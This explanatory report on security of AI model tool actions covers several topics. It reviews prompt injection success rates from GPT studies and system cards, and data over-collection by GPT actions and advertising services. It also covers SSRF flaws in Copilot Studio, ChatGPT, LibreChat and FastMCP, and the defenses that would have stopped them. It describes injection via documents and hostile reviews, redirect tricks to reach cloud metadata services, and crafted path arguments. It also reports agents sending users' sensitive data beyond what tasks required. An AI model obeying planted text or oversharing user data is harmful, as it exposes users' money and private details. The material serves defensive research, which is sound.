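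With actions, users can no longer freely mix plugins in one chat, but a single GPT can still have one tool that reads untrusted text and another that acts for the user. For example, a GPT that can browse the web and book rooms can read a stranger's text and spend the user's money in the same conversation. When Wu and colleagues examined the most popular GPTs in OpenAI's store, about a fifth combined custom tools with built-in ones. Web browsing was the most common built-in tool, present in 85.5% of the GPTs that had any.

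### Planted text in popular GPTs

In a December 2025 study, Wu and colleagues also tested whether text from outside the chat could make popular GPTs misuse their tools. The GPTs ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers tried to make the image generator in 48 GPTs, the code runner in 40 and the web browser in 65 do things that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as producing a violent picture. They delivered the same basic requests in three ways.

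| Where the GPT found the request | Share of tests in which it misused the tool |
|---|---|
| In a chat message | 40.5% |
| In another application open on the computer, which ChatGPT's desktop app could read | 92.2% |
| In a document added to the GPT's stored knowledge | 95.4% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the GPTs' defenses were weaker against instructions that did not come directly from the user. The large difference supports this, since the basic requests were the same. It is less clear how the result applies to someone reading an ordinary web page, because the researchers told each GPT to follow the text in the application or document. A real victim would more likely ask for a summary, and harm would occur only if the model departed from that request.

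The test therefore measured how well OpenAI's content rules held up when a forbidden request arrived by a different route, not how often planted text overrides the user. The misuse tests also left out custom actions, so they do not show how often a GPT would make an unwanted call to an outside service.

The scoring also raised the figures, because Wu and colleagues made three attempts in each case and counted a success if at least one worked. If the attempts were independent, a 92.2% success rate over three attempts could correspond to a rate as low as 57% per attempt.

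### How often attacks work on recent models

Companies now publish prompt injection test results when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, covers two main tests of indirect attacks, in which the hostile text comes from a third party instead of the user. OpenAI runs the first test itself, using GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to attack other models. The second, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, consists of 1,810 selected attacks on models that write code, use tools or operate a computer, with goals such as stealing data and making unauthorized payments.

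Anthropic's published results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show more clearly what happens when an attacker keeps trying. The technology news site VentureBeat reported them in an article on the model's February 2026 system card.

| Test | Model | Counted over | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Each query | 3.77% |
| OpenAI's indirect attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Each query | 0.21% |
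| Gray Swan's selected attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan's selected attacks | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Up to 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |
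| Writing code in a restricted setting | Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |

These percentages come from different attacks, tasks and scoring methods, so they cannot be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. Both companies have also released newer models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

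The clearest improvement is between OpenAI's two models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18 on OpenAI's test and about three on Gray Swan's. Different scoring may explain some of that gap, but training probably matters too. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra. A model trained against one attacker will probably resist that attacker better than it resists an unfamiliar one, so Gray Swan's result is likely the better guide to new attacks.

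Astra also did well in a smaller test that resembles the web-page problem. OpenAI gave models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where posts encouraged them to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behavior, so Sol's rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary browsing.

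None of these tests isolates OpenAPI actions. OpenAI used to run two that came closer, one on connectors and one on search and function calling. It retired both because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Those scores are good evidence that recent models resist the attacks in those tests, but new attacks could still succeed.

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the restricted coding test but often failed when it operated a computer through its screen, so results from one setting don't necessarily apply to another. An action that returns a few numbers is much less likely to expose the model to hostile text than one that returns web pages or customer reviews.

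### One attempt and many

Whether 0.21% or 17.8% is a comfortable number depends on how often an attacker can try. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards, *p* was 17.8%. The formula gives 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attempts did not all have the same independent chance of success. Attacks probably succeeded easily on some tasks and almost never on others.

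Suppose a test contains 100 tasks and a single attack succeeds on 10% of them on average. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding on any task, an attacker with 15 attempts per task will succeed on about 79 of them. If attacks always succeed on ten tasks and never on the other 90, the attacker will still succeed on only ten. A test has to repeat its attacks to tell these two models apart, so Gray Swan's figure over 15 attempts provides information that a per-query average doesn't.

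In ordinary use, one piece of text may reach many people, which gives an attacker many attempts. Suppose 10,000 guests ask their assistants about the hotel and every assistant reads the same hostile review. At a success rate of 0.21%, the review would steer about 21 assistants. The real number could be much lower, since GPT-Red is a more specialized attacker than most people who write hostile reviews. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also points out that the earlier model's results measure success in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

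The real number could also be higher, because an attacker can practice in private. If the assistant is public, the reviewer can open an account, set up a similar conversation and revise the text until it works. The guests' assistants would then see only the final version, so a platform that counted failed attempts against those guests would find none, even if the reviewer had discarded 200 drafts.

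## What user data do actions send out, and are users told?

An assistant can send an outside service more personal data than a task needs even when nobody is attacking it. Prompt injection is one cause of leaks, but ordinary parameter descriptions can also cause them.

A parameter description is in practice a request for data. The model reads it, looks through the conversation for something that fits, and writes that into the call. The hotel's version of `searchRooms` has two narrow parameters, for the date of arrival and the number of nights. Another builder might write a version with a single free-text parameter:

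```yaml
parameters:
  - name: request
    in: query
    required: true
    description: The full user query, with any relevant background.
    schema:
      type: string
```

Suppose a user asks for a quiet room for two nights from March 12 and mentions that they are having chemotherapy at a hospital nearby. With the first version, the model sends a date and the number 2, because there is no field for anything else. With the second, it might send this:

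```json
{
  "request": "Quiet room for two nights from March 12, 2027. The guest is having chemotherapy at the hospital nearby."
}
```

The hotel can find a free room either way, but in the second case it also learns about the guest's illness. `in: query` puts the text in the request's address, which web servers routinely log, so the diagnosis may stay on the hotel's systems long after the search.

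The second builder may have had a good reason to use free text, which lets the hotel's search software handle requests such as "quiet" that the first version cannot express. A short optional parameter for room preferences would also allow these requests, and the model would be less likely to include anything else.

### What builders ask for

In *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*, Jaff, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured what data GPT builders request. They took links to GPTs from a dozen independent directories and OpenAI's store, then downloaded each GPT's public specification from OpenAI, which contains the schema of every action but not the GPT's hidden instructions. By May 2024 they had collected specifications for 119,274 GPTs. The first version of the study counted 2,596 distinct actions, and the revised version, published at the Internet Measurement Conference in 2025, covers 4,592.

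Only 4.6% of the GPTs had actions, but 82.9% of those actions came from third parties. The researchers counted an action as third-party if its web domain differed from the GPT's. A builder who runs an API on a second domain would count as a third party, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

To find out what data the actions collected, the researchers gave a language model the name and description of each parameter and had it choose one data type from a list. They started with Android's list of data types for phone apps. When nothing fitted, the model could answer "Other", and the researchers used a second prompt to decide whether to add a new type for the leftovers, merge them or drop them. The final list in the revised study had 145 types. The researchers checked the labels by hand and found that about 92% were right.

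That accuracy is good enough for common types of data. It is less reassuring for rare ones, because with one label in twelve wrong, a type that appears in 0.1% of GPTs could consist entirely of mistakes. These are some of the 2024 figures:

| Data requested | Share of GPTs with actions |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous user-generated data, such as text from the conversation | 65.9% |
| Search history within the app | 28.6% |
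| Websites visited | 16.7% |
| Approximate location | 11.7% |
| Name | 10.3% |
| Email address | 7.7% |
| Precise location | 2.4% |
| Passwords | 1.0% |

Services need much of this data to work. A weather service needs a location, for example, and a mailing service needs an address. Collecting credentials is harder to justify. In the revised study, 9.1% of GPTs with actions collected them, mostly API keys, although OpenAI forbids it. The builders usually wanted to sign in to another service or manage it for the user, and OAuth is designed for this. Unlike an OAuth token, a password that the user types into the chat enters the context window and is then passed as an ordinary argument.

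Some builders may not have known what data their GPTs were collecting. Nearly 2% of GPTs with actions included an action called OpenAI Profile, which could retrieve a user's phone number and email address. OpenAI had used it as an example in its GPT editor, and Jaff and colleagues suspected that many builders had left it in by accident.

### An action that serves advertisements

AdIntelli, an advertising service, appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs with actions. Its schema had fields for the GPT's name and description and for keywords from the user's conversation. The model chose the keywords and the platform sent them to AdIntelli, which could use them to select an advertisement.

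If the hotel's assistant included this action, "chemotherapy" could be one of the keywords, even though AdIntelli has no part in finding the room the user asked for. Jaff and colleagues found that AdIntelli could also try to connect what one person says in several GPTs, as advertisers do across websites, because it receives keywords from many of them. They did not know whether any such service did this.

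OpenAI at first prohibited advertising in GPTs but later dropped the ban from its policies. It still discouraged builders from collecting their own usage analytics. During the crawl, 175 GPTs with actions disappeared, including 61 with advertising or analytics actions. The researchers could only infer why each one disappeared.

Advertising has since reached services that use MCP, though it is rare. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of it on 579 (0.57%) of 101,363 endpoints that anyone could query without signing in. Repeating a query returned almost the same advertisements. Changing the query's topic, or just adding an intention to buy, returned substantially different ones, although the topic made no difference for 45% of the tools.

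Only 9.3% of the advertisements were explicitly labeled as sponsored. The model receives even a labeled advertisement as text and may leave the label out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore want each paid item to carry a separate marker that the user's app can display regardless of what the model writes.

### Several actions in one conversation

When a GPT has several actions, their arguments and responses all enter the same context window. A guest's name that the model collected for a hotel action is still there when the model fills in a call to an advertising service.

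Jaff and colleagues estimated how far this could spread data. They drew a network in which two actions were linked if they appeared together in a GPT, and counted the data types that each action could gain from its neighbors. These were the five most connected actions in the 2024 study:

| Action | Data types in its own schema | Additional types it could be exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| webPilot | 7 | 22 |
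| Zapier | 5 | 20 |
| AdIntelli | 2 | 19 |
| Link Reader | 7 | 14 |
| Gapier | 12 | 6 |

In the most extreme case, AdIntelli was exposed to 19 additional data types, including names, email addresses and browsing history. That is 9.5 times the two types in its own schema. Averaged over all data types, exposure rose by 2.3% through direct neighbors, and by 4.3% when neighbors of neighbors were included.

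These figures describe what could happen, because a service cannot read the context window. AdIntelli receives only the arguments the model writes for it, so it gets the guest's email address only if the model includes it. A loosely worded parameter such as "context keywords", or text in a response that steers the model, makes that more likely.

In 2024, few GPTs could have passed data between separate services. Of those with actions, 90.9% had only one. Of the rest, 55.3% connected to more than one domain, which is about 5% of all GPTs with actions.

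The apps that OpenAI introduced in October 2025 make such combinations easier, because users can connect several to ChatGPT themselves. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) confirms that these apps share one chat context, and reports that their number grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026.

### What users could find out

OpenAI required every public action to link to a privacy policy, but did not require one for the GPT as a whole. Users had to read each action's policy to learn where their data might go, but according to Jaff and colleagues, the GPT's page did not list its actions.

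In the 2024 study, the researchers downloaded a privacy policy for 86.7% of the actions, but many of the policies were useless. Nearly 40% were exact copies of another action's policy. Of the policies that appeared at least four times, a third belonged to another service, such as GitHub or Google, 27% were empty, and 3.8% were an image one pixel wide.

To compare the policies with the schemas, the researchers had a language model pick out every sentence in the policies about data collection. The model then labeled each item in the action's schema by whether those sentences disclosed it clearly, disclosed it vaguely, contradicted it, contradicted one another about it, or left it out. If several labels applied, the researchers kept the one most favorable to the builder. In a hand check of 84 items from 20 actions, 85.7% of the labels were correct.

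| Data requested | Clearly disclosed | Left out of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 48.3% | 38.1% |
| Name | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| Precise location | 18.9% | 64.2% |
| Passwords | 12.5% | 83.3% |
| Purchase history | 0% | 100% |

Moon Wallet, an action for trading cryptocurrency, requested 108 items of user data, including payment details. Its privacy policy mentioned none of the financial data. The builder had used a standard policy template without replacing the placeholder for the product's name.

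Only 5.8% of actions disclosed everything they collected. The study's summary describes these disclosures as clear, but the detailed results also count vague ones, and one of the listed actions had 20 vague disclosures and no clear ones. The standard was otherwise strict, since an action failed if its policy omitted even one minor setting, such as the order of search results. Nearly half of the actions disclosed more than half of what they collected. The failure of some policies to disclose the collection of passwords and locations is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the 5.8% figure.

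OpenAI's more detailed rules for the 2026 plugins require a published policy that covers the categories of data, the purposes, the recipients, how long the developer keeps the data and what control users have. Users can read the policy before they install the plugin. The 2024 results are a reason to check whether these policies match the schemas, because some actions had empty policies even though every action was required to have one.

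Users get less information during a chat. OpenAI tells them that "relevant parts" of their input may go to a third party and that ChatGPT may ask for approval first. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that data could also leave ChatGPT without the approval step that actions use. According to Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*, OpenAI fully fixed this flaw on February 20, 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

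### From the schema to the actual call

In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Xue and colleagues (2025) came closer to observing GPTs in use. They opened 10,000 GPTs in an automated browser and intercepted the requests that each page sent to OpenAI. These requests contained the schemas of the GPT's actions but not the calls to outside services, which OpenAI's servers send without passing them through the user's browser. The study's findings on data collection, like those of Jaff and colleagues, therefore rest mainly on schemas.

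Wei and Xue sampled GPTs evenly from three levels of popularity and found that 1,568, or 15.7%, offered outside services, compared with 4.6% in the larger crawl. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports 109 of 500 sampled GPTs, or 21.8%. Popular GPTs probably have actions more often than the many that people abandon, so no single figure describes the whole store.

They also used a small language model to sort the data into four broader categories: personal identifiers, conversation text, financial information and health information. Conversation text was the most common, collected by 738 of the 1,568 GPTs. This agrees with the larger study, where miscellaneous user-generated data was the most common. Free-text parameters therefore seem to be the main concern, because a user's question can contain anything.

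Wei and Xue then looked for GPTs that collected data they did not need. They gave the language model the instructions they had extracted from 1,293 GPTs and the data each one collected, and it flagged 18 GPTs. The researchers tested these by hand, talking to each GPT until it called its service, and confirmed eight. Four others were the model's mistakes. The researchers could not test most of the rest, usually because the service was unreachable.

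Six of the eight collected email addresses. A GPT that made online résumés asked users for a "desired password", even though its server generated its own. Anyone who entered a password they used elsewhere disclosed it unnecessarily.

The count of eight out of 1,293 may be too low, because the researchers tested only the GPTs that the model had flagged and would have missed any that it wrongly cleared. They also judged whether data was necessary by its type. A weather forecast needs a location, so a schema with a `location` parameter would pass, whatever the model later wrote in it.

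Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, examined the arguments that models send to tools. They gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal details, along with tools such as a calendar, a map and a weather service. In one test, a user wanted the weather for a cardiology appointment. The weather service needed only the city, but the call included the clinic's street address and a note about the appointment. When a user wanted to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks.

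Between 81% and 88% of the calls contained sensitive data that the tool did not need. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. The results show that a model can send a medical detail through a parameter that looks harmless in the schema, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because they come from 20 requests written to contain private details and from models that are now well out of date.

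Newer agents have a related problem when they pass data from one tool to another. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents, including Codex and Claude Code, with requests designed to make them read a user's data and send part of it to someone else. For example, a user might ask an agent to email an auditor the date of a payment, and the agent might attach the whole record, including the card number. A panel of language models judged that the agent sent more than the user intended or the task required in 759 of 2,337 tests (32%). On a separate set of test agents, about 92% of the cases the paper's system reported were correct.

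A schema shows which fields a builder created and how the builder described them, but the data sent may differ. The model may send less than the schema lists, because it can leave an optional field empty or never call the operation. It may also send information the schema doesn't suggest, such as a diagnosis in a field meant for a city. The schema doesn't show what the service stores or sells afterward.

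### Asking for less

The simplest fix is to give each parameter a narrow purpose and, where possible, a type that cannot hold a sentence. OpenAI now requires this of plugin developers. Their tools must not request the full conversation or broad background "just in case", but may ask for a brief statement of what the user wants if it noticeably improves the tool. The free-text version of `searchRooms` would break this rule, but an optional field for room preferences could comply.

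Even with narrow parameters, a model can put a clinic's street address in a location field, so Li and Xu built software that edits each call before the assistant sends it. The software can delete an optional field, replace an address with a city, or change the title of a calendar entry to "Appointment". On 307 calls by the three models, it reduced the researchers' score for unnecessary sensitive data by 81% to 92%, and every edited call remained valid for its task.

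The software can remove only what it recognizes. By default, it found about 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and an optional component for recognizing names and places raised that to 74%. It also has trouble when the tool needs the sensitive text, as when a map service must receive a clinic's name or address to give directions there.

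## How can an action turn the platform's own servers against it?

Narrow parameters limit what data an action sends, but the builder still chooses where the platform sends it. This can allow server-side request forgery (SSRF). A builder could replace the hotel's server address in the schema with the address of a machine inside the platform's own network. If the platform doesn't check the address, its server will contact that machine and may show the builder the response.

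### Requests from inside the network

Companies usually keep databases and administrative tools on a private network, where machines can connect to one another but a firewall blocks connections from the internet. Some of these systems require no password because their owners rely on the firewall. The server that sends action requests often sits inside such a network, and it has to contact outside addresses for customers. If it accepts any address, a customer can use it to reach systems behind the firewall.

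Cloud computing adds an especially valuable target, the metadata service, which the cloud provider runs at an address that only machines in its cloud can reach. A program on a rented machine often needs access to other cloud services, such as a database. To avoid storing a password on the machine, the program can ask the metadata service for a temporary access token for the identity that the owner has assigned to the machine. Anyone who obtains the token can do whatever that identity is allowed to do. *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio*, from Tenable, a security company that found one of the flaws below, describes metadata services as a common target and notes that Microsoft's Azure, Amazon and Google each have one.

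This attack doesn't require deceiving the model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not prevent it. The builder writes a schema with a bad address, opens the assistant and asks for the operation. The model proposes the call as requested, and the platform takes the address from the schema.

SSRF is also much older than actions. Christopher Jess of the software security firm Black Duck noted in SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* that it has been in the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web security risks, since 2021. Platforms therefore had established defenses to draw on when they introduced actions.

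### Copilot Studio and the redirect

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom assistants, a builder can set certain user phrases to trigger an HTTP request. The builder types the address into the editor instead of importing a schema, but the risk is the same, because Microsoft's servers contact an address a customer chose.

Microsoft had anticipated the problem. When Tenable's researchers tested Copilot Studio in 2024, it blocked requests to the address of Azure's metadata service, even when they wrote the address in another notation or used a domain name that resolved to it.

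The researchers got through with a redirect, which websites use to send visitors to a moved page's new address. They entered the address of a server they controlled. Copilot Studio checked only that address and accepted it, and the server then redirected the request to the metadata service. Tenable had already used the same technique against three other Microsoft products.

The metadata service guards against stray requests by requiring a particular header and rejecting requests that appear to come through an intermediary. But Copilot Studio let builders add headers, and a flaw in how it handled them allowed the researchers to meet both conditions.

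The researchers obtained an access token and used it to see what else Copilot Studio's identity could reach. That identity had access to an internal database and could retrieve its master keys, which allow reading and writing. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's infrastructure, so the researchers sent their request through Copilot Studio, and the database responded. They could also contact other machines on the same local network without restriction.

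Tenable got into this internal infrastructure and confirmed, through tests from several customer accounts, that customers shared it. No other customer's information appeared immediately accessible, but Tenable did not know how much damage an attacker could have done with write access.

According to the timeline in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF*, Tenable reported the flaw on June 21, 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it five days later. Tenable noticed fixes by July 18, and Microsoft was still rolling them out on July 23. Customers did not have to do anything, because the product runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said in an August 6 advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure*, that it had fully mitigated the problem.

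The public CVE catalog of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2024-38206. Tenable's advisory gives CVE-2024-7790, but Tenable's blog post and Microsoft both use CVE-2024-38206.

### The same weakness in custom GPTs

In November 2025, more than a year after Tenable published its findings, news outlets reported a very similar flaw in ChatGPT. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found it while building a custom GPT. According to SecurityWeek, the actions feature did not properly validate the addresses that builders entered.

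Underhill (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions*, describes how the attack got past two obstacles. Krut's first attempt failed because ChatGPT accepted only HTTPS addresses, while Azure's metadata service uses unencrypted HTTP. Krut then used an outside HTTPS address that redirected to the metadata service, and OpenAI's servers followed the redirect without checking that the new address also used HTTPS. The metadata service also required a special header, which Krut supplied through the setting that lets builders send an API key in a custom header.

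Krut obtained a token for the interface that manages Azure resources. SecurityWeek reported that the token could have given access to the cloud infrastructure that ChatGPT runs on. Neither report describes Krut using it to open a database or read anyone's data, so how much it could access is less clear than in the Copilot Studio case, where Tenable used a token to reach an internal system.

Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty program. OpenAI rated it high severity and quickly patched it. The reports do not explain what OpenAI changed, but the obvious fix for the weakness they describe is to check each redirect as strictly as the original address.

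### LibreChat's repeated repairs

LibreChat is open-source software that organizations can run on their own servers to offer a ChatGPT-like assistant. Its users can create agents with actions defined by OpenAPI schemas. A malicious user can therefore put the host organization's network at risk.

The first of LibreChat's flaws, CVE-2025-66201, became public in November 2025. According to MITRE's *LibreChat is Vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in Actions Capability* (2025), a signed-in user could write a schema that made LibreChat contact addresses only its server could reach. These included cloud metadata services, which might have let the user impersonate the server. Version 0.8.1-rc2, a release candidate for testing before the final release, fixed the flaw. LibreChat's release notes (2025) list new validation of addresses and domains in actions.

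That validation still left internal services exposed. Lisa Gnedt and Michael Koppmann of SBA Research, a security research center in Vienna, found that LibreChat 0.8.1-rc2 did not restrict which services an action could contact by default. *LibreChat Server-Side Request Forgery (CVE-2025-69222)* lists the internal RAG API as one service an attacker could reach. This component, which helps the assistant find relevant passages in uploaded files, is part of LibreChat's standard installation, so an attacker would not have to guess whether a particular organization had something worth contacting.

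Sources disagree about which version fixed this second flaw. The description in GCVE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026), which reproduces the official record, names 0.8.1-rc2 as both the vulnerable version and the fixed one. NVD's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats this. SBA Research lists 0.8.2-rc2 as the fixed version.

SBA Research is almost certainly right. The official record itself links to the 0.8.2-rc2 release, and LibreChat listed domain restrictions and SSRF protection among that release's highlights. The next flaw in the series, which resulted from the incomplete repair, also first appears in 0.8.2-rc2. An operator who trusted the mistaken description could stay on a vulnerable version.

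OSV's *CVE-2026-31945* (2026) explains what the second repair missed. LibreChat checked the host name in a URL but not the numerical address it resolved to. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into these addresses, and a domain's owner can point it at any address, including one inside a private network. A harmless-looking name could still lead to the RAG API or a metadata service.

OSV's *CVE-2026-31943* (2026) describes a fourth flaw. The same numerical address can be written in several ways, and LibreChat's check did not recognize internal addresses in one of the less common notations.

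| LibreChat flaw | Published | What the software failed to check | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66201 | November 2025 | Internal addresses in a crafted schema | 0.8.1-rc2 |
| CVE-2025-69222 | January 2026 | Internal services, under the default settings | 0.8.2-rc2 |
| CVE-2026-31945 | March 2026 | The numerical address behind a domain name | 0.8.3-rc1 |
| CVE-2026-31943 | March 2026 | Internal addresses in another notation | 0.8.3 |

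LibreChat had the same weakness outside actions. It lets users enter the address of their own model provider, and according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54033* (2026), it did not check that address before version 0.8.4-rc1. Each feature that accepts an address can reintroduce the weakness unless all of them use the same check.

LibreChat now blocks private addresses, metadata services and common internal service names by default, according to LibreChat's *Actions Object Structure*. It still allows every other domain unless the operator sets an allowlist.

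### FastMCP and the argument that changed the path

In Copilot Studio, ChatGPT and LibreChat, the vulnerability came from an address that the builder supplied. In FastMCP, it came from an argument, so an attack was possible even if the builder was honest and the server address was correct.

FastMCP is a toolkit for building Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. One of its components turns the operations in an OpenAPI schema into tools. CVE-2026-32871 was a flaw in the code that builds the address for each call.

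Suppose the hotel adds an operation for looking up a booking, with the path `/bookings/{bookingId}`. The model supplies the booking number, and the software puts it in place of `{bookingId}`. For booking 8841, the request goes to `/bookings/8841`.

Some characters have a special meaning in an address. For example, a slash separates parts of a path, and certain sequences mean "go up one level." Software should encode these characters when they appear in an argument, replacing them with codes that the receiving server reads as ordinary text. FastMCP inserted arguments without encoding them, so a specially written "booking number" could send a request outside the bookings section to another part of the hotel's API, such as a staff-only page.

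FastMCP also attached the credential the operator had configured for the hotel. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026), this defeated the component's main protection, which was offering callers only the operations in the schema. In a demonstration on a test server, a crafted argument reached an administrative function outside the schema. The server accepted the request because the credential was valid.

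FastMCP was acting as a confused deputy, much like the compiler at Tymshare.

An attacker who can call the tool could exploit the flaw directly by passing it a crafted value. In an assistant, the model writes the arguments, so an attacker might instead post a hotel review containing text that leads the model to use such a value. This would be less reliable than calling the tool directly, but someone with no access to the FastMCP server could attempt it. The advisories do not describe such an attack.

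Version 3.2.0 fixed the flaw in 2026. GitLab recommends encoding every path argument before inserting it, so that a slash in a booking number stays part of the booking number.

### Why the severity scores differ

Most published flaws have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scorers answer set questions about how hard an attack is, what access it requires and what harm it can do, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. Scorers often answer the questions differently for the same flaw.

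| Flaw | Published ratings |
|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, CVE-2024-38206 | 8.5 from Microsoft; 6.5 from NVD |
| ChatGPT custom GPTs | "High" from OpenAI; no score in the news reports |
| LibreChat, CVE-2025-66201 | 8.6 under CVSS 4.0; 8.1 under CVSS 3 |
| LibreChat, CVE-2025-69222 | 9.1 from GitHub; 8.1 from NVD |
| FastMCP, CVE-2026-32871 | 10.0 from GitHub; an earlier 8.5 alongside Red Hat's rating of "Important" |

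It is especially hard to judge whether the harm from SSRF spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. Microsoft decided that it does for Copilot Studio, and GitHub decided the same for LibreChat's second flaw, but NVD disagreed in both cases. Microsoft and GitHub's answer seems better, since the purpose of SSRF is to reach another system. GCVE's *CVE-2024-38206* (2024) shows that NVD also scored the Copilot Studio flaw as giving an attacker no ability to change data. But NVD had set that score by August 14, six days before Tenable published its account of write access to the database.

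Microsoft's own ratings are also inconsistent. According to Tenable, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its score of 8.5 falls in the high range.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66201* (2025) lists two scores for LibreChat's first flaw. They come from different versions of the scoring system, so the gap between them does not necessarily reflect a disagreement about the flaw.

The FastMCP flaw scores 10.0 if an attacker needs no account and the attack is easy. It scores 8.5, a figure listed in the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026), if the attacker needs some access and the attack is harder. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting fastmcp package, versions [,3.2.0)* (2026) notes that only an authorized client of the MCP server can exploit the flaw, which supports the lower score for a server that requires sign-in. The higher score makes more sense for a server that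 accepts anyone, because every caller is authorized.

A severity score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Snyk gave 0.27% for the FastMCP flaw, despite its maximum severity score, while in October 2026 GCVE listed about 4.6% for LibreChat's second flaw.

### Which defenses would have worked

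The table compares the standard defenses, assumed to work as intended, with the causes of the four cases. "LibreChat" refers to the two flaws from 2025.

| Defense | Copilot Studio | ChatGPT | LibreChat | FastMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed services | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Check the numerical address, including after every redirect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Block metadata services | Stops the token theft | Stops the token theft | Only in part, because other internal services remain reachable | No |
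| Send requests through a separate proxy that cannot reach internal systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encode arguments | No | No | No | Yes |

An allowlist is the simplest defense when an operator knows which services people need. For LibreChat, SBA Research recommends a non-empty list whose entries specify the protocol and port. A port is a number that identifies one service on a machine, and an entry with only a domain name permits every port at that domain. If the operator adds an internal service to the list, users' actions can contact it.

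Allowlists suit ChatGPT and Copilot Studio less well, because their customers want to connect services that the platforms' operators don't know about. A business can still limit its workspace to approved domains. That protects the business's data but doesn't stop a dishonest builder with a different account from attacking OpenAI's network.

A platform that accepts unfamiliar addresses should look up the numerical address behind each name and refuse it if it is internal, whatever notation the builder used. It should then connect to the address it checked rather than look up the name again, because the domain's owner may have changed the answer in between. LibreChat added protection against such a switch in version 0.8.3-rc1. The platform should also handle redirects this way or refuse to follow them.

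Blocking the metadata service removes the easiest route to cloud credentials but leaves databases and other internal services exposed. Underhill also recommends limiting the permissions of the machine's cloud identity. In the Copilot Studio case, the stolen token would have been much less useful if the identity had been unable to retrieve the database's master keys.

A separate outbound proxy is a machine that sends requests for the platform but has no connection to the platform's internal systems, so the network blocks a request to an internal address even if the software's check misses it. This would also have stopped attacks using LibreChat's later flaws, which used domain names and alternative address notation to get past the check but still sent requests to internal addresses. It could also have protected Microsoft's database, which accepted requests from Copilot Studio because of where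 Copilot Studio was in the network. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-69222* recommends similar controls for LibreChat, including network rules that block requests to internal addresses and metadata services.

None of these network defenses would have stopped the FastMCP attack, because the request went to the right server and only the path was wrong. Encoding the argument prevents this. As a second check, the software can compare the finished path with the one in the schema and refuse the call if they don't match. Builders can also choose narrow types. If `bookingId` must be a whole number and the software enforces that, the argument cannot contain a slash.

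The hotel can also limit the damage by issuing a key that works only for the operations in the schema. A crafted booking number might still send a request to the staff-only page, but the hotel's server would refuse it.

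## Whose authority does a call carry, and how have sign-in flows failed?

A key restricted to the operations in the schema limits what a caller can ask the hotel to do, but not whose bookings the caller can act on. That depends on whose authority the request carries, which the builder decides by choosing an authentication setting.

### Nobody, the builder or the user

| Setting | Whose authority the hotel sees | What the credential tells the hotel | Suitable operations |
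|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody's | Nothing | `searchRooms` and other public information |
| API key | The builder's | Which builder's assistant is calling | Operations that are safe for every user of the assistant |
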